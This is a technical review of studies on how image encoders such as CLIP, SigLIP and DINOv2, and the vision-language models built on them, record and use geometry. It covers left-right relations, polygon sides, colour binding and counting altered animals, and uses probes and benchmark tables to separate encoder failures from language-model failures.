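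SigLIP and DINOv2 are more evenly matched on whole solids, despite their different training objectives. In *GIQ*, Michalkiewicz, Sokhal and colleagues (2025) probed encoders on 224 polyhedra, training on computer renderings and testing on photographs of paper models whose shapes the probe had never seen. From a single photograph, a linear probe on DINOv2 could tell with up to 93% accuracy whether a solid looks the same after a quarter turn. In another test, the probe had to decide whether two pictures showed the same solid from different angles. On easily confused solids, a non-linear probe reached 69% on SigLIP and 67% on DINOv2, while people averaged 68%. Most other encoders struggled to exceed 60%. Both SigLIP and DINOv2 were far better at detecting a symmetry than at distinguishing similar solids.

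### Pentagons, hexagons and a ridge regression

None of these probes shows whether CLIP can use the geometry when it matches images to captions. The confusion of pentagons with hexagons could come from the image vectors or from how CLIP matches them to words, and a further result from *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* helps distinguish the two.

Each test picture contains three coloured figures on a white background, chosen from six shapes in seven colours, which makes 13,244 combinations. The caption lists the three, as in "blue circle, green star, red pentagon". CLIP ranked the right picture first for only 3.5% of the captions. When the researchers fitted a ridge regression that maps caption vectors onto image vectors and used the mapped captions as queries, the right picture came first for 72.3% of them.

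The regression doesn't change the image vectors, so any information it uses to find the right picture was already in the pooled embedding. The researchers didn't recount the pentagon–hexagon mistakes after adding it, but the new score limits how many can remain. About 69% of the combinations contain at least one pentagon or hexagon. If the image vectors didn't distinguish the two shapes, each of these pictures would look the same to CLIP as at least one other picture, with a pentagon swapped for a hexagon or the reverse, and CLIP could choose correctly at most half the time. Even with no other mistakes, its score couldn't exceed $0.31 + 0.69 \times 0.5 \approx 65\%$. Its actual score was 72.3%, so the image vectors must contain at least some information that distinguishes pentagons from hexagons.

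This is an access failure, in which a probe (here, the regression) can read a property from the pooled embedding, but comparing the embedding with any of the captions tried does not reveal it. The confusion also depends on how many figures each picture contains. With one figure per picture, the researchers could match all 42 captions one to one with the right pictures, and they attribute the mistakes to several figures having to share one vector.

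The map cut the distance between captions and their pictures by 85%, but it didn't make the two sets of vectors alike in structure. A measure of how well the spacing among captions matches the spacing among pictures barely moved, from 0.00580 to 0.00578. The two spacings agree only loosely to begin with, with a correlation of 0.51. For circles of different colours the correlation is −0.21, so captions that are close together tend to belong to pictures that are farther apart. The regression also doesn't show that captions could ever be made to distinguish angles 5° apart, a much finer difference than the whole side that separates a pentagon from a hexagon.

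## Left and right in CLIP's image embedding

A CLIP photo search for "a dog to the left of a sofa" returns pictures of dogs and sofas, but the sofa is on the left about as often as the dog. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) measured this failure in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* using a benchmark called What's Up. In ordinary photographs, a model can often guess the relation from the objects, since mugs are usually on tables. Kamath and colleagues therefore photographed each pair of household objects in four arrangements, such as a mug on, under, left of and right of a table, with almost the same camera position and lighting. The benchmark contains 205 of these sets of four pictures.

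For each picture, the model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition, so random guessing scores 25%. CLIP's ViT-B/32 scored 31% and its ViT-L/14 scored 26%, while people got every picture right in a sample of 100.

Kamath and colleagues also checked whether a relation corresponds to a consistent direction in CLIP's embeddings. If it does, the vector for "mug on table" minus "mug under table" plus "bowl under table" should land closer to "bowl on table" than to the bowl's other three positions. This worked for 9% of the combinations, averaged over four CLIP models. The same arithmetic with colours (red mug minus yellow mug plus yellow bowl) worked for 61%. Guessing would give 25%. Relations probably score below chance because the two mug vectors are almost the same, so the sum stays close to "bowl under table", one of the wrong answers.

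Larger models don't do better. Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque (2023), in *What's left can't be right*, compared four OpenCLIP models on about 15,000 choices between left and right. ImageNet accuracy rose from 63% to 78% across the four, but left-right accuracy stayed at 50%. Both groups blame the training captions. Only 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B contain a spatial preposition such as "under" or "left of", and contrastive training can usually match a picture with its caption without one.

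But a score at chance could mean that the embedding doesn't record which object is on the left, or that it records this in a form that no caption's vector matches. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, distinguished between these possibilities in ten encoders trained on captions, including OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 versions of CLIP, a ConvNeXt from OpenCLIP and three sizes of SigLIP 2.

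### Splitting an embedding with a mirror

Flipping a photograph horizontally swaps left and right and changes little else. Let $z(I)$ be the pooled embedding of picture $I$, and $z(FI)$ the embedding of its mirror image. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou split the embedding into two parts:

$$z^+ = \frac{z(I)+z(FI)}{2},\qquad z^- = \frac{z(I)-z(FI)}{2}.$$

The two parts add up to $z(I)$. The mirror leaves $z^+$ alone and reverses the sign of $z^-$.

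Suppose an encoder outputs (4, 3) for a dog left of a sofa and (4, 1) for the mirror image, ignoring the usual scaling to length 1. Then $z^+ = (4, 2)$ and $z^- = (0, 1)$. A caption with the vector (1, 0) scores 4 against both pictures and can't tell them apart, but a probe with the weights (0, 1) gives 3 and 1. For any weights $w$,

$$w\cdot z(I) - w\cdot z(FI) = 2\,w\cdot z^-,$$

so a probe or a caption can distinguish a picture from its mirror image only through $z^-$. In the real encoders this part is small, with a length of about 0.05 where the whole embedding has length 1.

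What's Up has 206 photographs that show an object to the left or right of a piece of furniture, two for each of 103 object pairs. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained linear probes on these photographs and always tested a probe on pairs it hadn't been trained on.

A model that favours the word "right" will get nearly all the "right" pictures correct and nearly all the "left" pictures wrong, so Mostajabdaveh and Zhou fixed the caption and compared its scores for a photograph and the photograph's mirror image. This comparison can still mislead, because one SigLIP 2 model favoured the mirrored photographs whatever the caption. It scored the correct picture higher 35% of the time, and it scored the same picture higher 35% of the time when the caption named the opposite relation, so it was not consistently reversing left and right. The last column below corrects for this bias, so that 50% means the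 caption made no difference.

| Encoder | Probe on whole embedding | Probe on $z^-$ | Caption comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67% | 77% | 51% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 82% | 91% | 47% |
| OpenCLIP ConvNeXt | 94% | 99% | 50% |
| SigLIP 2 (so400m) | 65% | 94% | 50% |
| Range over all ten | 65–94% | 77–99% | 47–51% |

The first two columns show that the pooled embedding contains information about left and right, and the last shows that comparing the embedding with captions recovers none of it. This is an access failure, like the confusion of pentagons with hexagons. The first column is the fairer estimate of what one embedding contains, because computing $z^-$ requires embedding both the photograph and its mirror image.

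The probe may be detecting the position of one object rather than a relation between two. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou located the objects and found that the furniture always sits near the centre of the picture and hardly moves between the two photographs of a pair. Only the smaller object changes sides, and its side of the frame gives the right answer for 101 of the 102 pairs they could check. The embedding therefore only has to record that something small is on the left, not that it is the mug and the other object is the chair.

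### A million captions

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested whether rewording the captions would help. They tried 22 ordinary pairs of phrasings, and the best pair for each encoder scored 48% to 56% on object pairs that they hadn't used to choose it. They then searched a million generated captions per encoder, but nine of the ten encoders stayed near chance, with median scores of 49% to 56%.

The exception was ConvNeXt, for which the search found a pair of captions that reached a median of 68%. The winning caption begins "somewhat a picture of the the blanket lies on", which people are unlikely to use as a search query.

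A formula accounts for both results. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the vectors of the "left" and "right" captions, $\Delta\mu$ the difference between the average embeddings of the "left" and "right" photographs, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the embeddings within each group. If the embeddings in each group follow a bell curve, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot\Delta\mu}{2\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma\,\delta}}\right),$$

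where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction is half the gap between the two groups along the caption direction, measured in standard deviations. A gap of three standard deviations gives $\Phi(1.5) \approx 93\%$, and a gap of a tenth of one gives $\Phi(0.05) \approx 52\%$.

The formula's predictions for left and right differed from the measured accuracies by 1.6 percentage points on average. With the best possible direction in place of $\delta$, the formula predicts 93.5% accuracy, while real captions averaged 50.2%. The two groups of photographs are far apart, but the caption directions are almost perpendicular to the line between them. ConvNeXt separates left from right better than the other encoders do, so a caption that points only slightly in the correct direction is enough to raise its accuracy.

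### Pooling keeps the axis and loses the side

In the What's Up photographs, the position of one object alone reveals the answer. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou removed that clue by cutting two objects out of photographs and pasting them onto a plain background in four arrangements, with the first object left of, right of, above or below the second. The objects are always upright. In the left and right versions they occupy the same two positions, so the pictures differ only in which object is where. There are 300 sets of four pictures.

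The table separates axis (whether the objects are side by side or one above the other) from side (which object is on the left).

| Encoder | Axis, pooled | Side, pooled | All four relations, pooled | All four, captions | All four, patch tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 100% | 51% | 48% | 25% | 82% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 100% | 59% | 51% | 28% | 81% |
| OpenCLIP ConvNeXt | 100% | 54% | 49% | 29% | 95% |
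| SigLIP 2 (so400m) | 100% | 46% | 48% | 31% | 99% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Across all ten encoders, probes on the pooled embedding identify the axis 99.8% to 100% of the time but identify the side at close to chance, so they score about 50% on the four relations together. The last column comes from a fixed calculation that finds the patches matching each object's name and compares their positions. It recovers 81% to 99% of the relations, so the information is present in the patch tokens and is lost when the encoder pools them into one vector. The NoReGeo probes on geometry diagrams read all 50 tokens, so this loss can't have lowered their scores.

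A linear probe might miss information that a more flexible classifier could find. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou repeated the test with small neural networks and two other non-linear methods, and only ResNet-50 scored above 60%, at 61%. To check that 600 examples were enough, they added to the embeddings an artificial signal of the same strength that no linear probe can detect. The non-linear methods found it at least 98% of the time.

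A simple model reproduces the whole pattern. Suppose the pooled embedding were a sum of vectors for the objects present and vectors for the places they occupy:

$$z = \text{dog} + \text{sofa} + \text{left} + \text{right}.$$

Swapping the dog and the sofa doesn't change this sum, so it doesn't show which one is on the left. Placing one above the other replaces "left" and "right" with "top" and "bottom", so the sum still distinguishes horizontal from vertical arrangements. In What's Up, the sum changes from "mug + chair + left + centre" to "mug + chair + right + centre", and a probe can detect the difference. Real embeddings are more complicated, but a sum like this would be enough to produce the scores in both tables.

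### Cluttered photographs

The probe on the pooled embedding did worse on everyday photographs than on the clean What's Up photographs. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also tested it on 1,224 left-or-right statements about photographs from COCO, a large collection of captioned scenes, and it scored only 48% to 53%, no better than guessing from the text alone (50%). Harder pictures don't fully explain this, because on the 635 statements about frequent combinations of objects, the calculation on the patch tokens got 72% to 75%, while the probe got 48% to 54%.

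So for ordinary photographs the problem looks like a pooling failure, which better captions wouldn't fix. The patch tokens also score lower on these photographs than on clean pictures, and some of the labels may be the reason. A program that locates both objects and compares their centres got only 78%. Hoehing and colleagues point out that many statements in this collection require a change of perspective, for example when "left" means the left-hand side of a person facing the camera.

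### Colours stay attached to their objects

CLIP also confuses pictures in which two objects have swapped colours, but for a different reason. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tested CLIP on computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, and was right 50% to 56% of the time, depending on the set of scenes.

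They then trained linear probes to name the colour of a particular object, such as the cube, and tested them on combinations of colour and object that hadn't occurred in training. The probes were 95% to 99% accurate on the image embedding and 99% to 100% accurate on the text embedding. As a check, they trained encoders that recognised every colour in a scene without linking it to an object. Probes on those image embeddings were only 66% accurate, so a long vector doesn't by itself make the link easy to recover. Accuracy from the image embedding fell from about 90% for scenes with two objects to about 60% for scenes with many.

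CLIP's colour errors therefore come mostly from failing to use information that its embeddings already contain. A linear map on the text embeddings, trained on captions with swapped colours, improved CLIP's choices on several benchmarks without any change to the encoders.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, explain why the probes work. They found that the embedding of a two-object scene is close to the sum of one vector per object, and these sums account for 75% to 92% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. They could also subtract the vector for a red cube, add the one for a blue cube, and get an embedding close to that of the changed scene. Swapping the colours of a red cube and a blue sphere changes the sum, because a blue cube and a red sphere have different vectors. Swapping the two objects' positions gives the same sum, unless an object's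 vector also depends on its position. This could be why pooling preserves colours much better than left and right.

They also explain why captions don't match these object vectors. In CLIP, no simple rule seems to turn a colour and a shape into the vector for the coloured object, so the image and text encoders have to learn the combinations separately and may produce mismatched vectors for new ones. When they trained small models from scratch on enough combinations, the models did learn such a rule, in which colour and shape interact by multiplication, and could match new objects to captions.

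### Rebuilding left and right from the patch tokens

Since the patch tokens contain the missing information, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou propose storing a little more of it. For each picture they compute

$$X = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} x_j\,p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the vector of patch $j$ and $x_j$ its horizontal position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. A second vector $Y$ does the same for vertical positions. Multiplying $X$ by the text vector for "dog" gives a negative number if the patches that match "dog" are on the left and a positive one if they are on the right.

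For example, a picture might have four patches in a row, at positions −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. The patches match "dog" with strengths 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and "sofa" with strengths 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each strength by its patch's position and averaging gives −0.2 for the dog and 0.2 for the sofa. For the query "dog left of sofa", the method subtracts the dog's value from the sofa's, which gives 0.4 for this picture and −0.4 for its mirror image. It multiplies this difference by a suitable weight and adds it to CLIP's ordinary score. A query that names no relation keeps its ordinary score.

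The method's accuracy depends on how the patch vectors are computed. When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou passed ViT-B/16's final patch tokens individually through CLIP's projection, the method was correct on only 13% of the What's Up left-or-right comparisons, far below chance. When they used each patch's contribution to the pooled embedding instead, it was correct on 77%.

They tested the method on 118,287 COCO photographs, where every wrong answer shows the same two kinds of object in the reverse arrangement.

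| | CLIP's ordinary score | With the position vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct picture beats a reversed one, left/right | 51–53% | 81–96% |
| Correct picture beats a reversed one, above/below | 50–53% | 78–93% |
| Correct picture first among 21, left/right | 5–6% | 37–75% |

Part of the improvement on What's Up doesn't depend on finding the named objects. When given the names from a different pair of photographs, the method still scored 52% to 88%, compared with 69% to 99% with the right names. The larger object is always a chair, an armchair or a table, so the wrong names probably still distinguish furniture from small objects.

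The method's two extra vectors triple the storage per picture, or double it after compression. The method also needs each query split into an object, a relation and another object. When a simple program did this for queries written in ordinary language, it succeeded on only 37% of the left/right ones, and average accuracy fell from 87% to 63%. On ordinary COCO captions the method makes searches worse. For the 6.5% of captions in which the program found a relation, the right photograph came first 19% to 30% of the time, compared with 29% to 53% without the method. The position term ranks pictures well when they all contain the named objects, but across a whole collection it varies enough to push the right picture below others.

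An object detector that finds both objects is about as accurate, but it has to run again for each picture and query, or store the positions of everything it finds. The position vectors can be stored in an ordinary search index.

### What the text encoder keeps

A caption's vector also comes from pooling. The text encoder computes a vector for every word or part of a word, and CLIP uses the one at the end of the caption. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) tested what information that vector retains by changing one colour ("red" to "blue") or relation ("on" to "beneath") in a caption of up to five sentences. They then used a linear probe, trained only on the original captions, to predict the new colour or relation, and scored it by its accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing.

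| Input to the probe | Colour | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of the words in the caption | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| CLIP's vector for the caption | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| CLIP's tokens for the edited word | 0.92 | 0.93 |

CLIP's caption vector retains 94% of the colour score that simple word counts give, but only 19% of the relation score. The last row is less impressive than it looks, because it shows only that a word's tokens identify that word. Much of the loss comes from encoding five sentences in one vector. With a single sentence, CLIP retains 98% of the colour score and 52% of the relation score, so the gap is smaller but remains.

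Results for word order are even worse. When Garg and Shani swapped the objects, as in "cat on mat" and "mat on cat", a probe told the two kinds of caption apart only 57% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from plausibility, because the original order usually describes the more likely scene.

Hoehing and colleagues found that the vectors for the captions "X to the left of Y" and "X to the right of Y" have an average cosine of 0.989, compared with 0.790 for two unrelated nouns. For CLIP to distinguish a picture from its mirror image, training would have to separate the two caption vectors along the direction that separates the pictures' vectors.

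### Training on captions about left and right

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested whether more captions about relations would help CLIP tell left from right. They trained 24 ViT-B/32 models from scratch on 373,528 pictures and varied the share of captions that state a true spatial relation from none to all. Accuracy on What's Up's left and right photographs averaged 50.0% and didn't rise with that share. Even when every caption stated a relation, the vectors for "left" and "right" had a cosine similarity of 0.987. Training on captions that were wrong half the time gave the same accuracy. Linear probes did predict left and right from the pooled embeddings about nine percentage points more accurately in models trained on true captions than in models trained on the partly wrong ones. So the models learned something from the relation words, but it didn't help them match pictures with captions.

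They then put each picture's mirror image in the same batch, with the same caption except for the reversed relation word, so that the model needed the relation to match pictures to captions. The three models trained this way scored 47% to 53%, below the 55% the researchers had set in advance as the limit for a negative result. Linear probes could still distinguish left from right in the pooled embeddings about 71% of the time.

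Fine-tuning CLIP has given mixed results. Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned it on four million captions with prepositions, and added a copy of each with the opposite preposition as a wrong answer. The model learned to narrow its choice to the two versions, but not to tell which was right. Hoehing and colleagues pasted generated objects onto backgrounds and put both left-right arrangements into the same batch. This raised accuracy on left and right in natural photographs from 49% to 56–57%. The gain is small, but it appeared for both "left of" and "right of", so a fixed preference for one of the words can't explain it.

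Models can learn left and right from contrastive training in a much simpler setting. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, used images that were rows of ten pixels, with one or two pixels containing a number that stood for an object. The captions had the form "17 is on the left of 19". After training on pairs drawn from 15 objects, small encoders could match the correct caption to pairs of five other objects, which they had only seen alone. Accuracy depended mainly on the number of objects in training, and adding positions for the same pairs made little difference. A version with two-dimensional images of 16 pixels reached 98% accuracy on new pairs.

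Yamamoto and colleagues also worked out how these encoders tell left from right. In one attention head, the class token gives more weight to the object farther to the right, and in others to the one on the left. If a head gives 80% of its weight to the right-hand object, a dog on the left and a sofa on the right contribute $0.2\,\text{dog} + 0.8\,\text{sofa}$ to the summary, and the reverse arrangement contributes $0.8\,\text{dog} + 0.2\,\text{sofa}$. With equal weights, the two summaries would be the same. When the researchers removed the part of the attention that depends on position, accuracy fell to about 50%, although the encoder still recognised which objects were present. The position vectors in Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's repair work in much the same way, except that a formula sets the weights.

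The small encoders succeeded with reversed pairs appearing less often in their batches than in those of the full-sized encoders that failed. In the ten-pixel experiment, a batch of 50 contains the reverse of a given pair only about one time in five, while every batch in the mirror-image experiment contained it. The difficulty must therefore come from something other than how often the loss depends on telling left from right. The toy pictures contain only the objects and their order, and each relation is a single token. The toy encoders also went through their data 10,000 times, compared with about 440 times in the mirror-image experiment. Because the two studies differ in all these ways at once, they can't show which one matters.

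## What language models do with the geometry an image encoder supplies

A vision-language model usually works from the patch tokens, so it can use details that CLIP loses when it pools those tokens into one vector. The tokens reach the language model through a small network called the projection layer. A wrong answer about a simple figure can therefore occur because the encoder didn't record the detail, the projection layer lost it, or the language model received it but didn't use it.

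Vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 did badly on simple geometric figures, and researchers disagreed about why. Some blamed the language model, because a linear probe could recover the right answer from the encoder's output. Others blamed the encoder, because it gave similar vectors to different shapes.

### Crossing lines and touching circles

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduces BlindTest, a set of seven tasks that need almost no knowledge, such as counting the crossings of two lines, deciding whether two filled circles touch, and naming the letter circled in red in a word. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude averaged 58% accuracy, where guessing gives 24%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 78%.

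Some errors seem to come from learned associations rather than poor perception of the image. When a picture contained six to nine overlapping circles arranged like the Olympic rings, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "5" 99.7% of the time. With pentagons in a similar arrangement, it did so only 11% of the time.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested in isolation the image encoders of two small open models, Phi-3.5-Vision, which uses CLIP, and the smallest LLaVA-OneVision, which uses SigLIP. They averaged the patch tokens of each frozen encoder and trained a linear probe on the average.

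| | Line crossings, probe | Line crossings, whole model | Touching circles, probe | Touching circles, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision (CLIP) | 99.5% | 33.1% | 99.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B (SigLIP) | 100% | 37.8% | 100% | 83.6% |
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 50% | 50% |

Probes placed after the projection layer scored at least 99.6%, so that layer isn't the source of the errors. Both models scored close to chance on line crossings. Their circle scores are also weaker than they look, because 10 of the 16 gap sizes in the benchmark's design leave the circles apart, so a model that always answered "no" would be right about 62% of the time.

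The probes show that the encoders record something that goes with crossings and gaps, but that may be quite a simple thing. Averaging the tokens $p_j$ before applying the weights $w$ gives

$$w\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_j p_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j w\cdot p_j,$$

so the probe scores each patch token separately and averages the scores. If a token at a crossing scores 1 and every other token scores 0, the average rises in equal steps with the number of crossings. The probe then needs only a detector for a feature visible in one small region, which is local shape. It doesn't need the course of the two lines across the picture.

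The probe also has a much narrower task than the language model. It answers one question, and it learned to do so from 4,410 labelled drawings of line pairs, or 8,880 of circle pairs, made the same way as the test drawings. The language model has to work out from a question's wording which combination of thousands of numbers matters.

Even within one task, a probe may work only for cases like those it trained on. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained a probe on circles whose edges overlapped or stood apart by a twentieth of a diameter. It also made no mistakes when the distance was a quarter of a diameter, but a probe trained at that distance did at least 18% worse on the close pairs. Only a few of the many dividing lines that separate the easy cases also separate the hard ones.

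The language models behaved like the probe trained on easy cases. Claude 3 Sonnet counted overlapping circles correctly 30% of the time, but at least 96% of the time once the shapes no longer overlapped. Ordinary training pictures probably contain many clearly separated shapes and few that nearly touch, so they would do little to teach a language model the exact boundary. If so, the encoder supplies the information, but the language model has never learned to use it.

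Comparing models that share an encoder gives more direct evidence about the language model's part. LLaVA-OneVision comes in several sizes with the same SigLIP encoder. On BlindTest, the version with a language model of 0.5 billion parameters averaged 19% and the version with 72 billion averaged 46%, so the larger language model made much better use of the same encoder's output.

### Animals with an added leg

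Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested models on pictures that contradict common knowledge. They altered one detail of well-known subjects, giving an Adidas logo a fourth stripe or a puma a fifth leg, and asked models to count. Five leading models of early 2025 made no mistakes on the unaltered subjects. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17% overall and 2% for animals, and about three-quarters of their answers gave the normal count.

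The researchers then trained probes at three points in the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals, using 5,598 pictures for training and 696 for testing. They repeated the experiment on pictures cropped to the legs and on drawings of four or five rectangles.

| | Whole animal | Cropped to the legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.3% | 96.0% | 99.4% |
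| Probe after the projection layer | 91.2% | 93.4% | 98.4% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 95.4% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 42.0% | 65.5% |

The model answered "4" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, so its score of 49.7% is what it would get by always giving the same answer. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides this with memorised knowledge.

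Some of the information is lost on the way, since the probe's accuracy drops from 95% to 89%. But the much larger drop, 39 points, comes between the language model's last layer and its answer. With the cropped pictures, the last layer had lost almost nothing, yet the answers were even worse. The language model keeps the leg count, or something correlated with it, through its last layer and then often picks the wrong word.

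Memorised knowledge can't be the whole reason. It gives no cause to expect four rectangles in a drawing rather than five, yet the model was right on only 65.5% of these drawings. A language model this small may just be bad at counting.

The 95% on animals may also overstate how well the encoder's output captures the number of legs. An image generator drew each animal with the normal number of legs, and the researchers then had it add another. If the four-legged pictures in the probing set skipped that editing step, the probe could have learned to recognise traces of editing instead of the extra leg. The rectangles don't have this problem, and for them the encoder's output separates four from five almost perfectly.

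Models trained to point at objects are better evidence that encoders can supply a leg count in general use. Moondream, which has only two billion parameters, counts by listing the coordinates of each object it finds. It counted the altered animals' legs correctly 74% of the time. The 72-billion-parameter version of Molmo, which can also point, was correct on 90% of the questions where it pointed and 49% of all the questions. Molmo pointed on only some questions, possibly those with easier pictures, whereas Moondream's counting mode always points. These models have their own encoders, so their success doesn't prove that the commercial models received the same information.

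### Heptagons and a cluster plot

The evidence against the encoder comes from *Forgotten Polygons* (Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2025), which tested 13 models on 2,000 regular polygons with three to eight sides, in various colours, sizes and rotations. The models had to name each shape and, separately, count its sides. The table gives the accuracy on naming, then on counting, for five of them.

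| Model | Pentagon | Hexagon | Heptagon | Octagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0% / 0% | 5% / 90% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 54% / 72% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 99% |
| Janus-Pro | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0.6% / 4% | 65% / 77% |
| Molmo 7B | 47% / 7% | 93% / 94% | 55% / 51% | 87% / 94% |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 100% | 68% / 78% | 92% / 58% | 49% / 71% |

All of the language models always gave the correct number of sides for each kind of polygon when asked in text alone.

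Rudman and colleagues then used t-SNE to plot the encoders' vectors in two dimensions, so that near neighbours stay close together. In LLaVA-OneVision and the other open models, only triangles and squares formed their own clusters, while hexagons, heptagons and octagons overlapped. The original vectors showed the same pattern. On average, 99.1% of the 20 drawings closest to a triangle were triangles, but only 41.1% of those closest to a heptagon were heptagons, and most of the rest were hexagons or octagons. Rudman and colleagues call the encoders "shape-blind".

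If the six shapes are equally common, 41% is well above the 17% that random neighbours would give, so the vectors do record something about heptagons. Neighbours and clusters also depend on whatever varies most in the drawings, here probably size, colour and rotation.

Suppose an encoder described each drawing with two numbers. One is for size, spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the other is for shape, 0 for a heptagon and 1 for an octagon. With 333 drawings of each shape, about 11 of a heptagon's 20 nearest neighbours would be heptagons, and the two shapes would look like a single band on a plot. But a linear probe that checked whether the shape number was above 0.5 would classify every drawing correctly.

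Rudman and colleagues' own results include an example of this. LLaVA-OneVision named every hexagon and every octagon correctly, although the two shapes overlap in the plot of its encoder's output. The language model could only do this if the encoder's output distinguished them. The regression on CLIP's pooled embedding likewise found a difference between pentagons and hexagons that comparing the embedding with captions missed.

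The plot shows that the difference between a heptagon and an octagon is small compared with the other differences between drawings, and a language model needs more training to learn a small difference than a large one. Rudman and colleagues found that the shapes the models get wrong are also the ones books mention least, so the models had few chances to learn the word along with the shape.

The side counts point to the language model instead. GPT-4o recognised 92% of the heptagons and can state that a heptagon has seven sides, but it counted seven on only 58% of them. LLaVA-1.5 counted the sides correctly on 90% of the hexagons but named only 5% of them, and it miscounted almost every other polygon with more than four sides. A model that answered "6" for every polygon with more than four sides would have similar counting scores.

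When the experimenters labelled the corners of irregular polygons and told GPT-4o to use the labels, its accuracy at counting sides rose from 7% to 93%. The encoder evidently passed on the labels and their approximate positions. But reading off letters or numbers is easier than following an outline, so this doesn't show that the model could see the sides.

### Rotated figures and connected lines

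In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) also varied how much information pictures contain besides geometry. They showed models two pictures and asked whether rotating one would give the other. The table shows how often two commercial models recognised a rotated copy.

| Pictures | Rotation | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects | 90°, 180°, 270° | 99.0% | 85.3% |
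| Sketches of the same kinds of object | 90°, 180°, 270° | 84.8% | 73.2% |
| Handwritten characters, 50 scripts | 10° to 90° | 70.2% | 55.1% |
| Printed English letters | 10° to 90° | 53.4% | 78.6% |
| Handwritten English letters | 10° to 90° | 39.1% | 37.0% |

Qiu and colleagues argue that the models rely on familiar content and struggle when only the geometry is left. The models do worse on sketches than on photographs of the same objects at the same angles, which supports this. But a photograph also has colours and textures that survive rotation, so a model can match it to a rotated copy without using geometry.

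Familiarity explains the results on characters less well. GPT-5.2 recognised rotated copies more often in the 50 scripts, many of them rare, than in English. This was partly because it answered "yes" more readily on the scripts, where it wrongly accepted 19% of the pairs that showed different characters. Counting both kinds of pair, it was right 76% of the time on the 50 scripts, 74% on printed English and 68% on handwritten English. Gemini, however, did better on familiar print, scoring 89% on printed English and 77% on the scripts.

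They also compared the encoders' vectors for a character and its rotated copy. In CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 the similarity fell as the angle grew, most steeply in DINOv2. These similarities don't settle which part of a model is at fault, because an encoder could give rotated copies similar vectors either by recognising a shape at any angle or by giving all characters similar vectors.

An earlier model had similar trouble with a test that psychologists had designed to need no schooling. Kosoy, Dahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the Components of Geometric Understanding in Vision Language Models*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro six figures, five of which shared a geometric property, and asked for the odd one out. When all six had the same orientation, the model did nearly as well as American adults at one angle and worse at others. It did worst when each figure was rotated randomly, though the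 rotations hardly affected the people.

*TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) tests models on mazes of lines that differ only in topology, meaning properties that survive any stretching or bending, such as whether the parts are connected. No small region of the picture is enough to give the answer. At the easiest level, seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 12% and 33%. Only three of the five answer options were ever correct, so guessing among those three gives 33%. The test doesn't show whether the encoder or the language model caused the failures, but it does show that these models couldn't follow connections across a whole picture and that their object recognition scores didn't predict this ability.

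### How the models of late 2026 do

Current models are much better at simple figures. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five other leading models on 55 benchmarks, including BlindTest and the one by Vo and colleagues, and averaged the results into scores for 34 capabilities. On two-dimensional spatial reasoning, Astra scored 96.0 and people 95.8, while the other five models scored between 79 and 89. On counting, Astra scored 82.7 and people 94.0. The gaps were larger on tasks that require measurement, such as reconstructing a three-dimensional scene from several views, where Astra's error was about 2.3 times that of a specialised model.

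Models newer than those of early 2025 still answered from expectation. GPT-5, released in the second half of that year, scored 31% on Vo and colleagues' benchmark and 5% on the benchmark's animals. In a newer test, *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), it counted correctly in 93% of unaltered pictures but only 15% of altered ones. For nearly all the altered pictures it got wrong, it gave the usual number. Rasheed and colleagues' averages don't show how much Astra still does this.

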